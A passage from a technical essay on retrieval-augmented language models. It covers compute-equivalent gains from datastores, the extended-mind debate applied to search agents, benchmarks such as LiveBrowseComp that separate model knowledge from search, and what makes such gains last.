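The middle model scored 0.741 with retrieval. Subtracting 0.25 leaves 0.491, and 0.6907 / 0.491 = 1.407, so e^(−0.7968·z) must equal 0.407, which gives z = 1.129. Since 10^1.129 is 13.5, a plain model would need 13.5 × 2.48 × 10²² = 3.34 × 10²³ operations to match that score. The middle model needed 7.04 × 10²², so the multiplier is 4.74. The raw scores roughly support this. The middle model's 74.1% lies between the 71.1% and 76.3% of the two largest plain models, so the multiplier has to be between 2.5 and 10.4.

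The multipliers rise once and then fall. Fang and colleagues attribute the rise to retrieval working better with a better model, and the fall to diminishing returns. The rise is probably an artefact. They take C′ from the curve but C from the actual training run, so a plain model that lies off the curve distorts the ratio. The second model did better than the curve predicts, and the largest did worse. Taking both numbers from the curve gives multipliers of 7.8, 4.9, 4.3, 4.0 and 4.0, which never rise and level off at about four instead of dropping below three.

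Five models are too few to show which version is right. The last multiplier is the least certain, because its C′ is nearly three times the compute of the largest plain model, so the curve has no data there. In both versions, retrieval was worth more to the smallest model than to the largest.

The gain can also be defined as how much compute retrieval saves at a fixed score. Davidson and colleagues note that this gives a different number if the gain varies with scale. The middle model scores 66.2% without retrieval, and for that score, a rough interpolation between the two smallest models with retrieval gives a saving of 5.8 times, instead of 4.74.

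### Unseen text and leaked questions

The smallest model had trained on only 147 billion tokens, about an eighth of the datastore, so its gain might have come from text it had not trained on. To test this, Fang and colleagues rebuilt its datastore from exactly the text it had trained on. The model scored 58.6% on MMLU with this datastore, 60.6% with the full one, and 48.7% with none. So about five-sixths of the gain came from text the model had already trained on.

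By contrast, performance on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, depended heavily on having Wikipedia in the datastore. The two smallest models had trained on only part of Wikipedia, and a datastore limited to a similar share of it improved their scores much less.

Retrieval could also have raised the scores by finding the test questions, since 14.1% of MMLU questions and 32.0% of the mathematics problems in MATH-500 appeared in the data. Fang and colleagues removed every retrieved document that shared a run of 16 tokens with an MMLU question or 26 tokens with a MATH-500 problem. The MMLU gain hardly changed, while the MATH-500 gain shrank but remained substantial.

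This check catches copies but not paraphrases or translations. They did not apply it to SimpleQA, where the task is to find a document that states the answer.

### Where retrieval helps most

On MMLU, the average multiplier was 6.2 for science and mathematics, 3.5 for the social sciences, 2.5 for the humanities and 9.3 for the remaining subjects, which include medicine. One would expect retrieval to help most with subjects that require memorised facts. Fang and colleagues suggest that technical knowledge may be harder to absorb in training, and that a longer context may give the model more room to process a question.

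Part of the pattern comes from measuring the gain in training compute rather than in points. For the smallest model, retrieval added similar amounts in science and mathematics (12.5 points) and the social sciences (11.4 points), but the compute multipliers were 6.8 and 3.4. Plain models improve more slowly in science and mathematics as compute grows, so matching each point gained there takes a larger increase in compute.

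The individual subjects are just as mixed. The 6.4-billion-weight model's biggest gains included those in medical genetics, world religions, philosophy and high-school physics. In physics, the gain was 16.9 points with the full datastore but 5.7 with a sample the size of the model's training data, which shows how much can depend on a few documents.

Fang and colleagues also found that adding retrieval changed the 6.4-billion-weight model's answers to 28.1% of the MMLU questions, while moving to the 12.6-billion-weight model changed 39.7%. They infer that when retrieval fails to help, the model has usually ignored the retrieved text rather than been misled by it. The comparison is only weak evidence for this, because two separately trained models will disagree on many questions by chance, especially when both are guessing.

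The differences between whole tests are much larger than those between subjects. Fang and colleagues gave the same datastore to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also tried voting, in which the model answers several times and the most common answer wins, and varied the documents from one attempt to the next. GPQA, the last test in this table, consists of graduate-level science questions that its developers meant to be hard to answer with a web search:

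| Set-up | SimpleQA | MMLU | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1.5% | 71.6% | 48.7% | 30.6% |
| Retrieval with reranking | 74.0% | 77.7% | 56.8% | 34.8% |
| The same, with voting and varied documents | not tested | 82.1% | 64.4% | 36.8% |

Without retrieval, the model answered almost no SimpleQA questions correctly; with it, the model answered three-quarters of them. On GPQA, all the techniques together added 6.2 points. Most of the gain came from physics, where the score rose from 28.3% to 38.3%, while chemistry and biology rose by three or four points.

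Fang and colleagues estimate that the full combination improves MMLU scores as much as 11 times the training compute would. The factor is 3.6 for retrieval with reranking and 2.1 for voting without retrieval. Multiplying those two gives about 7.5, close to the 8.1 they measured for the pair, so the gains roughly multiply on this test. These figures are rougher than the earlier ones because they use the curve from the five plain models, while Llama was trained on different data and on far more tokens per weight.

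### Dividing text between training and the datastore

A developer with a fixed amount of text could train on all of it, or hold some back for the model to look up. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, released in April 2026, Singh and colleagues studied this choice with small models. They trained models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion weights, on between 1 and 150 tokens per weight. They took the training text from one web collection and built datastores of up to 20 billion tokens from a part of it not used for training. Each smaller datastore was a subset of the larger ones, so that only the size changed.

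Their main measure was the perplexity of the right answer: how unlikely the model finds the correct response, whether or not it would have chosen it. They fitted this formula to each set of questions:

L = A·n^(−α) + B·d^(−β) + L₀ − g·n^(−δ)·s^(−ζ)·log(1 + η·r)

Here L is the perplexity, and n, d and r are the numbers of weights, training tokens and datastore tokens, in billions. The number of training tokens per weight is s, and the remaining letters are constants fitted to the data. The first three terms give the perplexity of a model without retrieval, which falls towards L₀ as the model and its training data grow. The last term is the reduction due to retrieval.

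The factors n^(−δ) and s^(−ζ) form the interaction term, which lets the benefit of retrieval depend on the model's size and its number of training tokens per weight. For Natural Questions, the set of search-engine queries, δ is 0.604 and ζ is 0.258. Tripling the model's size at the same number of tokens per weight therefore multiplies the benefit by 3^(−0.604), or 0.52, and training on ten times as many tokens per weight multiplies it by 10^(−0.258), or 0.55. The benefit shrank with model size on seven of the nine question sets with a reported fit, and grew on the other two, which test common sense and multi-step reasoning.

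Letting the benefit vary in this way reduced the formula's average error on withheld data from 7.0% to 6.3%. That is a modest improvement, but it appeared on all nine question sets.

Small datastores gave most of the benefit of retrieval. A datastore with one token per model weight, or three billion tokens for the largest model, gave a median of 91% of the largest improvement that Singh and colleagues observed.

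They also filled the datastore with text that the model had already seen in training. For models with 728 million to 3 billion weights, this gave 72 to 92% of the benefit that unseen text gave. The five-sixths that Fang and colleagues found on MMLU falls within this range, although their model was more than twice the size and they measured accuracy. The advantage of unseen text was largest for lightly trained models and almost disappeared for heavily trained ones.

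#### Results that depend on the measure

When Singh and colleagues measured accuracy on six multiple-choice tests instead of perplexity, the effect of model size reversed on most of them, with larger and better-trained models gaining more from retrieval. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a passage raises a small model's probability for the right answer from 1% to 5%, but raises a wrong option from 3% to 10%. Perplexity improves greatly, but the model still answers wrongly. A larger model might go from 30% to 36% on the right answer while its most likely wrong option stays at 33%, which barely changes its perplexity but makes its answer correct.

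Fang and colleagues also measured accuracy, and found that the gain from retrieval fell from 11.9 points for their smallest model to 5.5 for their largest. Their smallest model was twice the size of the largest in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, so both results could be right. Retrieval may help mid-range models most, because they can use a passage but cannot yet answer without it. Shao and colleagues have evidence that weaker models benefit less. Even with retrieval and 12 billion weights, Pythia models, an older open family, stayed close to guessing on MMLU.

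Singh and colleagues also worked out how many training tokens each datastore token could replace. On Natural Questions, the figure was 0.23 for models trained on one token per weight and 13.6 for models trained on 100 tokens per weight. The figure rose because heavily trained models improve so slowly with more text that even a small benefit is equivalent to a great deal of training, not because retrieval became more useful. Compute-equivalent gain has the same weakness, so it can rise while the improvement from retrieval shrinks.

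### Does a bigger datastore keep helping?

Shao and colleagues found that performance kept improving, "without obvious saturation", as their datastore grew to 1.4 trillion tokens. This is surprising if three billion tokens give most of the benefit.

The two studies covered different ranges of datastore size. The smallest datastore Shao and colleagues used was a random 1% sample, or about 14 billion tokens. For Llama 2 7B, one of their main models, that is already two tokens per weight. Their curves therefore begin after the point at which Singh and colleagues found most of the benefit. The largest datastore Singh and colleagues used had 20 billion tokens.

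Most of the gain from retrieval came with only a tenth of the datastore. Llama 2 7B answered 26.6% of Natural Questions correctly on its own and 34.6% with the full datastore. In a side experiment with a tenth of the datastore, it scored 33.2%, which is 83% of the gain. On MMLU, where the full datastore helped much less, a tenth of it gave 98% of the gain. These shares are approximate because the side experiment may have differed in other settings.

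The formula in *To Memorize or to Retrieve* is logarithmic, so it does not level off either. Beyond the smallest datastores, each doubling lowers perplexity by the same small amount. With η at one million, the highest value the fit allowed, the formula predicts that a tenth of the 1.4-trillion-token datastore gives 89% of the benefit of the whole. That lies between the 83% and 98% that Shao and colleagues measured. The match is loose, because the models, retrievers and measures all differ and the formula is extrapolated 70 times beyond its data, but it removes most of the apparent conflict.

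The choice of measure explains some of the rest. Shao and colleagues found the most persistent improvement in predicting ordinary text. On a broad collection of mostly web text, the plain model had a perplexity of 4.09, which fell to 3.87 with the best single-source datastore and to 3.50 with the full one. Much of this benefit, though not all, disappeared when they removed passages that overlapped with the text to be predicted. A bigger collection of web pages is more likely to contain a near-copy of any given page, so perplexity can keep improving for a long time without the model getting better at answering questions.

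Differences in model size explain less. In the formula, model size changes the total benefit but not the share of it that a given datastore provides. Singh and colleagues also tried versions in which model size changed that share. These versions fitted the existing models slightly better but were worse at predicting results for a model size left out of the fit.

A datastore's contents probably matter more than its size. Shao and colleagues made their smaller datastores by random sampling, so a 1% datastore held about 1% of Wikipedia, and a larger sample was more likely to include the page a question needed. Llama 2 7B scored 34.6% on Natural Questions, whose answers come from Wikipedia, both with all 1.4 trillion tokens and with Wikipedia alone, which is at most about 2% of the full datastore. On TriviaQA, whose answers come from Wikipedia and the wider web, the model scored 77.0% with the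 full datastore and 72.9% with the best single source.

Fang and colleagues similarly found that once the datastore held a good copy of Wikipedia, adding large amounts of general web text changed the SimpleQA score only slightly. A large, mixed datastore is useful mainly when nobody knows in advance which sources the questions will need.

### What the measure leaves out

A compute multiplier counts only the compute used in training. Building a datastore also takes compute, because the retriever has to process every token in it. Shao and colleagues used a retriever with 177 million weights, which needed two operations per weight for each token. That is about 1/120 of the compute needed to train a 7-billion-weight model on the same text.

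Preparing a datastore takes more compute with a larger retriever. Singh and colleagues used one with eight billion weights, and preparing the datastore for their smallest model took 12 times as much compute as training the model. By the same arithmetic, preparing Fang and colleagues' datastore took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. Including those operations would lower the multiplier for their smallest model from 5.3 to about 4.2, but would barely change it for their largest.

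The compute used to answer questions can matter more, because the system uses it for every question. Singh and colleagues estimate that retrieving five passages for a 128-token question adds about 3 × 10¹³ operations for their 3-billion-weight model, mostly to process the passages. Processing the question alone takes less than 10¹² operations, so retrieval increases the compute needed to process the input to about 40 times as much.

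A plain model with five times the training compute would be only about 2.2 times as large, if its developers kept the number of tokens per weight the same, and would use about 2.2 times as much compute per question. If retrieval improved the 3-billion-weight model as much as five times the training compute would, the larger plain model would use less compute in total after about 180 million questions. For each question, this estimate counts only the compute used to read the input. A shorter passage or a longer question would raise the number of questions needed.

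The 2023 estimates by Davidson and colleagues understate the compute needed to run WebGPT. They list it as unchanged, although a browsing model has to read new text at every step.

More training also improves a model at almost everything, while retrieval helps with some tasks and does little for others. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, retrieval made little difference on grade-school arithmetic problems, which already contain all the facts needed to solve them. For these problems, the retriever returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings. A compute multiplier of five on MMLU therefore does not make a system equivalent overall to a model trained with five times the compute, and anyone who includes such multipliers in a forecast of AI progress has to say which tasks they apply to.

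The multiplier also depends on the state of the sources, both on the day of the test and later, if the gain is to last. Fang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B several datastores and measured its accuracy on SimpleQA:

| Datastore | SimpleQA |
|---|---|
| Public copy of Wikipedia, November 2023 | 55.4% |
| Public copy of Wikipedia, June 2025 | 59.1% |
| Their own copy, June 2025 | 69.0% |
| Their own copy and all their other sources | 73.7% |
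| Their own copy and the pages cited by the question writers | 85.2% |

Scores with the two copies from June 2025 differ by almost ten points, probably in large part because the public copy often leaves out tables, lists and the fact boxes beside articles. Adding more than a trillion tokens of other text helped less than extracting Wikipedia properly. The last row is unrealistic, since nobody normally knows which pages the questions came from, but it shows that the model could have answered many more questions with better sources.

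Text that is better for training is not necessarily better for retrieval. In a comparison that Fang and colleagues cite, models trained on the web collection DCLM scored 53.4% on MMLU, while models trained on another, FineWeb-Edu, scored 42.9%. As datastores for Llama 3.1 8B, the two collections were almost equal, at 76.4% and 76.6%.

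## What the model knows and what it finds

An open-book score could measure the ability of the weights, of the whole system, or of the library that the system searches. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) shows why the distinction matters. ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, can browse the web and operate a computer. It correctly answered 91.4% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA. OpenAI compared it with o3, a model in the same family, and gave o3 a browser too because the agent can always browse. With the browser, o3 scored 95.4%.

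The o3 and o4-mini system card, which OpenAI (2025) had published three months before, reported a score of 49% for o3 without browsing. Comparing that score with the agent's in the new card would suggest an improvement of 42 points, but the agent scored four points lower than o3 when both could browse. Browsing raised o3's score by about 46 points, while o3 beat its predecessor o1 by only two points in the old card.

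Even the four-point difference is hard to interpret. OpenAI checked the agent's answers by hand and found cases where the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible flaws in the grading, such as facts that Wikipedia may have wrong. SimpleQA has about 4,000 questions, so four points is roughly 160 answers, but OpenAI did not say how many answers had doubtful grades.

The 46 points depend on the model as well as the library, because a library can't answer questions by itself and some models are too weak to use one. Still, a datastore can add a lot. Fang and colleagues used one to raise a small model's score on SimpleQA from 1.5% to 74%, well above o3's score without a browser. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an ability missing from a bare model may appear in the larger system around it, and that philosophers have made a similar point about people who use notebooks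 and calculators.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, describe two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind:

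1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. Most beliefs are like this, stored but not in use.
2. Stored information counts as a belief because of the role it plays in guiding what someone does.
3. The notebook entry plays the same role for Otto as the memory does for Inga.
4. The other differences between the two cases are superficial. Insisting that a belief has to be inside the head assumes the point in dispute.
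5. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, and part of that belief was outside his head.

Most of the objections concern the third and fourth steps. One is that Otto could lose his notebook, but Inga could also get drunk or suffer a brain injury. Another is that looking things up is slow, but a person with an unusually slow memory still has beliefs. A third is that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and learns the street when he looks. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" in *Memento's Revenge*, and replies that we could equally say Inga believes only that her memory holds the address. We don't, because she uses her memory without forming beliefs about it, and Otto uses his notebook the same way.

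The argument does not cover everything a person could look up. Clark and Chalmers listed four features that make Otto's case clear: he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he automatically accepts what he reads, and he consciously accepted each entry in the past. They were less sure that the last feature matters. They thought the internet would lack several of these features for most people. Clark later said that searching Google on a phone does not qualify, because people don't automatically trust what they find.

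Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto but walks to 51st Street because that is the address in his notebook. Lewis and colleagues did much the same with a language model. They kept its weights fixed, switched between two editions of Wikipedia, and got different answers about who the world's leaders were.

### Using something and being made of it

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, accept that people depend on their tools but deny that this makes the tools part of their minds. They open with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is "coupled to the mathematician". They point out that a nerve is coupled to the muscle it controls but is not part of the muscle. They use the term "coupling-constitution fallacy" for the inference that an object is part of a person's mind because the person relies on it.

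Adams and Aizawa think the kind of process inside the object is what matters. They propose that thinking must involve some non-derived content, which is content that doesn't get its meaning from convention. Ink marks mean 53rd Street only because people have agreed on how to use them, but a state of Inga's brain has its meaning without any such agreement. They also argue that brains process information differently from tools such as DVD players, so there is no reason to group them together in a science of the mind.

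Clark answers with the example of someone who solves a problem by picturing overlapping circles. Convention gives the overlap its meaning, but the picture is clearly part of the person's thinking. Clark also imagines Martians whose brains store images of printed words, and says we would happily call this memory. Adams and Aizawa reply that convention explains what circles on paper mean, but not how a mental image comes to represent those circles. They concede that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive, so the dispute has no agreed test.

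### A model with a search engine

A chatbot with web search does poorly on Clark and Chalmers' conditions. ChatGPT answers many questions without searching, its searches sometimes find nothing relevant, and chatbots sometimes override the results. The "2-step" description that seemed artificial for Otto is accurate for a search agent such as Search-R1, which first identifies missing information and then searches for it.

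kNN-LM comes much closer, because it looks up similar text before every word and always gives the results the same weight. Its datastore even consists of embeddings that the model itself computed. If any retrieval system has something like Otto's notebook, it is probably this one.

In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) describe "Digital Andy", which they built by connecting GPT-3.5 Turbo to a datastore of 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words. It answers questions about his philosophy without further training. They concluded that it does not qualify as an extended system. The design makes this plausible, because a separate program handles the retrieval and the model does not control whether anything is looked up. Smart and colleagues could also replace GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4o and keep the same datastore.

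In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) tried to turn the conditions into an engineering standard, namely that a lookup should take far less time than a step of reasoning. If lookups may take up 10% of an agent's time and each step of reasoning lasts one second, a store in the agent's own process, with a small embedding model alongside it, allows about 950 lookups per step. A store in the cloud with a remote embedding model allows 0.36, so even one lookup per step would exceed the 10% limit.

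Khan and Lipizzi tested this with agents that were supposed to avoid repeating actions. With a fast store, the agents repeated none of 12 actions, but with an extra delay of 110 milliseconds they repeated 7.2 on average. At that delay, the agents couldn't complete any lookup within the time limit. The experiment therefore shows that agents repeat actions when they can't consult their memory, but not that a fast memory is part of the agent. Clark and Chalmers also explicitly allowed for slow memories. Khan and Lipizzi reply that Otto's notebook is long-term memory, while their standard is for working memory.

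Making a store fast did not guarantee that agents would use it either. In another experiment by Khan and Lipizzi, agents saved up to 17 items in a fast store but read from it only once per run. Khan and Lipizzi conclude that the surrounding software has to make the agent consult the store. Mainen similarly argues in *The Library Theorem* (2026) that a model that "already knows" the answer and ignores its index is a closed system, whatever it has access to.

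Adams and Aizawa's test is harder to apply to language models than to people. A model's weights come from training on text, and words have their meaning by convention. If that makes the content of the weights derived too, both the weights and the datastore fail the test, so it can't distinguish between them. But the simpler half of their argument still applies. A score of 95.4% with a browser shows that o3 and the web together can answer the questions, but not that o3 knows the answers.

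Evaluators can measure how much a model depends on outside sources without settling what counts as part of a mind. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) defines an agent as having external memory if it needs more internal capacity to reach a goal when useful traces of the past are missing from its environment. The test compares agents of the same design in two environments with the same observations, actions and rewards, but in the second, no observation establishes with certainty what happened earlier. For retrieval, evaluators could measure how much larger a model has to be to reach the same score without its library, which is close to the compute-equivalent gain.

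### Answering search questions without searching

A search agent may use its browser mostly to check tentative answers it already has, rather than to discover new ones. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), published in May by a team from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, investigates whether this is so. The team began with BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that give obscure clues to a fact and are meant to require long browsing.

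It first tested six recent models without any tools, giving each four attempts per question and counting a question as solved if any attempt was right. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp this way. Across four benchmarks, the closed-book scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%.

Models with similar open-book scores could therefore differ widely in how much of the score comes from knowledge and how much from search. On BrowseComp, search raised MiniMax's score by 28.5 points, from 44.5% to 73.0%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 49.4 points, from 20.4% to 69.8%, which left the two about three points apart. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, search added less than ten points for three of the six models.

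The closed-book scores count a question as correct if any of four attempts succeeds, so they are higher than an ordinary user would see from one attempt. If MiniMax had the same chance p of success on every attempt at every question, then 1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.445 and p is about 14%. If it always got the same questions right, its single-attempt accuracy would be 44.5%. The true average lies between these two figures. The prompt also urged the models to commit to their best guess.

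The team attributes the closed-book successes mainly to broad knowledge from training. But BrowseComp had been public for a year, so its questions and answers may also have leaked into the training data. MiniMax's result gives some reason to suspect this. The model has 230 billion weights, fewer than any of the other models whose size is public, and a smaller model should know fewer obscure facts. Yet it solved 44.5% of BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the test with a fixed collection of documents, while the other five models solved 19.7–25.5%.

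This does not prove a leak. MiniMax may have trained on similar questions, and the closed-book settings differed between models. For example, the team switched off DeepSeek-V4-Pro's step-by-step reasoning, which may have lowered its score. Whether the points came from leaked answers or broad knowledge, they did not come from searching. But only broad knowledge would help with new questions about the same subjects.

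### Searching when the evidence is gone

The team's second experiment kept the search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer. It used BrowseComp-Plus because its documents are labeled by usefulness. All six models did worse than they had without tools, and their average score fell from 26.1% to 6.2%. MiniMax fell from 44.5% to 8.0%, and Kimi-K2.6 fell to 2.3%.

*LiveBrowseComp* presents this as a sign of "intrinsic knowledge dependence", in which an agent guesses from memory and searches mainly to confirm the guess. On this view, a good agent would ignore the useless results and keep a plausible answer. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* likewise describes search as leading agents to abandon correct initial guesses.

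However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of missing evidence, because the remaining documents included "hard negatives", which look relevant but do not help. An agent could therefore lose a right answer because it found no support, or because another answer looked better. The earlier result with accurate but distracting safety documents shows that extra text alone can cause such losses.

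The models also received different instructions. In the closed-book prompt, they were told to make their best guess when uncertain. The default search prompt instead included instructions to cross-check sources, note uncertainty and answer once they had enough information. An agent that follows those instructions may withhold a guess it could not confirm. Agents that reached the limit on steps or text were asked for a final answer, but the scores don't separate wrong answers from missing ones.

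Giving up a hunch can also be reasonable. Suppose an agent thinks its hunch has a 30% chance of being right. It expects to find support 80% of the time if the hunch is right, and 5% of the time if it is wrong. When it finds none, the chance falls to:

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 8%

The agent cannot detect that someone removed the pages. If a misleading document makes another answer look 15% likely, switching to it is the better choice. If no other answer looks more likely, the agent should still give its original guess when it has to answer. The fall to 6.2% probably includes both sensible switches and mistakes, and running the experiment without hard negatives would help separate the two.

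### Where the queries come from

The team also traced the key information in each query back to where it first appeared. For every model it examined, more than half of the queries used information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result. In later rounds, the share rose above 60%.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that the model uses search to confirm what it already knows. BrowseComp questions describe a thing without naming it, so a good human searcher would also think of candidates and look them up. Without a comparable figure for people, it is hard to say whether 60% is too high. A model can also form a new guess from something it has just read, and the guess would still count as its own if the name was not on the page.

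When a search did return supporting evidence, the four models tested used it in only 24.7–32.2% of cases. The team counted evidence as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. That rule excludes evidence that an agent returns to later, and it counts a page as unused if the agent already had the same fact from another source. Even so, rates this low suggest that agents often overlook evidence they need. In the news study, too, chatbots sometimes found the right report but answered from their own beliefs.

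The number of searches the agents ran is better evidence for the team's interpretation. On BrowseComp, the agents finished a cluster of questions after very few searches, as one would expect if they already suspected the answers. That cluster mostly disappeared when the team gave them questions about new facts.

### Questions about the last 90 days

The new benchmark has 335 questions, each with at least one clue that depends on a fact from the 90 days before the team built it. The facts come from databases of news, films, video games, sports, earthquakes and software flaws, and the team filtered out famous events. One question asks for the title of an eight-minute film from March 2026. One clue is that a company that produced the film has the same name as a budgeting method in which every cycle starts from zero.

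Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4–77.3% on BrowseComp. These scores are averages over four attempts, so they are lower than scores that count a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. The team reports a drop of roughly 25 to 40 points. The individual drops range from 13.8 to 35.8 points and average 28.6, and nine of the eleven are within the team's range.

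People found the two benchmarks about equally hard. A separate group of annotators solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, and took about as long on each set. The team concludes that the models scored lower on the new questions because they could no longer rely on memory.

A rough calculation can test this. Suppose a model already knows a share k of the BrowseComp questions and always gets those right, and that it solves a share s of the rest by searching. Its score is then k + (1 − k) · s. On the new questions k is almost zero, so the score there is an estimate of s. Solving for k gives the share that the model would have to know for memory alone to explain the fall:

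| Model | BrowseComp | New questions | Share it would have to know | Closed-book score, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 45% | 44.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 52% | 23.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 45% | 25.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 43% | 19.7% |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 43% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 37% | 22.5% |

The numbers match for MiniMax, but the other five models would have to know about twice as much as they showed even when given four attempts. One explanation, which would fit the team's account, is that a model can know too little to answer a question but enough to search in the right direction. In that case, the score can't be neatly split between knowledge and search, because each makes the other more useful.

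The new questions may also be harder for agents for reasons other than memory. All the agents used one search service, which may cover recent and obscure pages poorly, and the team acknowledges that scores may partly reflect its coverage. Testing the agents on old but equally obscure facts, with a closed-book check for each question, would help separate the effects of age and obscurity.

*LiveBrowseComp* also reports that rankings on older tests no longer predict performance reliably. The correlation between scores on BrowseComp and its Chinese version was 0.79, compared with 0.53 between BrowseComp and the new questions. With only eleven models, the 95% interval around 0.53 runs from about −0.1 to 0.86, so the difference could be due to chance. The four commercial models took four of the top five places on BrowseComp and the top four on the new questions. The clearest exception was DeepSeek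 v3.2, which rose from last on BrowseComp to sixth on the new questions.

This kind of test also goes out of date. GPT-6 Astra's training text runs to 30 April, after the film in the example appeared on 2 March 2026. A score below 2% for the May models is therefore weak evidence about newer ones, and evaluators need to repeat the closed-book test for each new model.

### Separating knowledge from search

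Requiring citations only partly separates what a model finds from what it already knows. *LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) checks answers only against the web pages that an agent cites, so an unsupported answer counts as wrong even if it is true. Its automatic judgments agreed with human reviewers on 94.5% of 946 answers. But an agent can still remember an answer and then find a page to cite for it. Liu and colleagues also kept the full record of 1,600 runs, including failed searches and abandoned candidates. Evaluators can use records like these to see whether an answer first appeared in a page or in the agent's own writing.

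A report that wants to separate knowledge from search needs most of the following conditions, with the same questions, number of attempts and instructions about guessing wherever possible:

| Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No tools | What the weights supply, including lucky guesses and leaked answers |
| Normal search | What the whole system can do with a given library on a given date |
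| Search with supporting documents removed and only irrelevant ones left | Whether the agent keeps, changes or withholds an answer that it cannot confirm |
| The same search with misleading documents added | How easily false leads draw the agent away |
| Supporting documents placed directly in the context | How well the model uses evidence when it does not have to find it |
| Same model with another library, and same library with another model | How far the score depends on each part |
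| Facts from after the training cut-off, with a new closed-book check | How well the agent searches when it cannot know the answer |
| An answer and a confidence level before the first search, then a full record of queries and pages | Whether the search found the answer, confirmed it or replaced it |

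## What counts as a lasting improvement

Testing a system with and without its sources shows how much they added on the day of the test. It does not show how much of the gain will remain next month, when the session is over and a publisher may have blocked the search tool. A gain can survive one such change and not another, so "lasting" has at least five senses:

- The gain survives the end of the session if the system still has it when a new one begins.
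- It survives removal of the source if the system can still do the task after losing the text that helped.
- It survives changes in the source if the system still answers correctly after someone edits that text.
- It carries over to new tasks if it helps with work other than the task that produced it.
- It passes on if copies of the model, or later models, have it too.

An online shop's returns page gives customers 30 days to send an item back. A chatbot could fetch the page when a customer asks about returns, or use a datastore that grows as staff add documents. An agent could keep notes on its own work. The developer could also train the model to search well, or train it on the page's text.

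| What provides the gain | New session | Source removed | Source changed | New tasks | Copies and later models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One retrieved page | Only if the system finds it again | No | Follows the edit, right or wrong | Only if the page covers them | No |
| Growing datastore | Yes | No | Yes, if someone maintains it | Those its documents cover | Only if the datastore goes too |
| Agent's own notes | Yes | Yes if the page goes, no if the notes go | Copied facts go out of date | Sometimes | Only if the notes go too, and not always then |
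| Trained skill of searching | Yes | The skill remains but finds nothing | Mostly yes | Often | Copies have it, later models need new training |
| Page trained into the weights | Yes | Yes | Keeps the old version | Partly | Copies have it, later models need new training |

### Three thought experiments

Suppose a fault takes the shop's search index offline. The systems that fetch the page or use the datastore go back to guessing. The agent trained to search still writes a sensible query but gets no results, as Search-R1 would without its copy of Wikipedia. The agent with notes can still answer if it keeps them in a separate file, but not if it finds them through the same index. The model trained on the page answers as before.

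A model that loses its index could even end up worse off than one that never had it. In *More Room for Language*, Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024) trained small models to fill in hidden words in Wikipedia articles. Some of the models had help from a second network, which read a paraphrase of the complete passage and so imitated a retriever that always finds the right document. The researchers then replaced this network with a simple connection and tested the language models alone.

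The models trained with retrieval stored fewer facts. On one set of fill-in-the-blank facts, the largest scored 41.5, while a model trained without retrieval scored 53.6. (The score is 100 if the right word is always the model's first guess and 50 if it is always the second.) The models trained with retrieval were slightly better at most tests of grammar but worse at following long passages. When Samuel and colleagues replaced half the paraphrases with unrelated text, the score on facts rose to 49.1, so the model stored more facts when it could rely less on retrieval.

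These models had fewer than 100 million weights and an unrealistically good retriever. Most chatbots also get their search tools after ordinary training, so their training did not push them to store less in their weights. Samuel and colleagues recommend adding retrieval after ordinary training for general-purpose models.

Now suppose the shop cuts the period to 14 days and edits its page. A system that reads the page gives the new answer, while the model trained on the old page still answers 30. The agent that copied the figure into its notes may do the same. But reading the page also exposes a system to errors. If a vandal instead changes "30" to "300", that system gives the wrong answer, while the model trained on the old page is still right.

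Live search can miss an edit too. In autumn 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues put test pages on websites they controlled, asked AI search services about them and logged every request (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused pages fetched for one user to answer another, and largely ignored websites' settings for how long a copy may be reused. After a page changed, answers could reflect the old version for 30 minutes to more than a day. The services also stored failed requests, so a page that once failed to load could stay out of answers after its owner fixed it.

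Finally, suppose someone copies the model's weights without the datastore or the notes. The copy keeps the skill of searching and anything else the developer trained into the weights, and that skill is useful as soon as the new owner connects the copy to another datastore. A later model trained from scratch gets nothing from the old weights, but it can read the old datastore and notes because they are ordinary text.

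### Notes that agents write for themselves

An agent can learn from its work without any change to its weights if it writes down what it found and reads the notes in later sessions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, built a system called ACE that divides this work among three roles, all played by the same language model:

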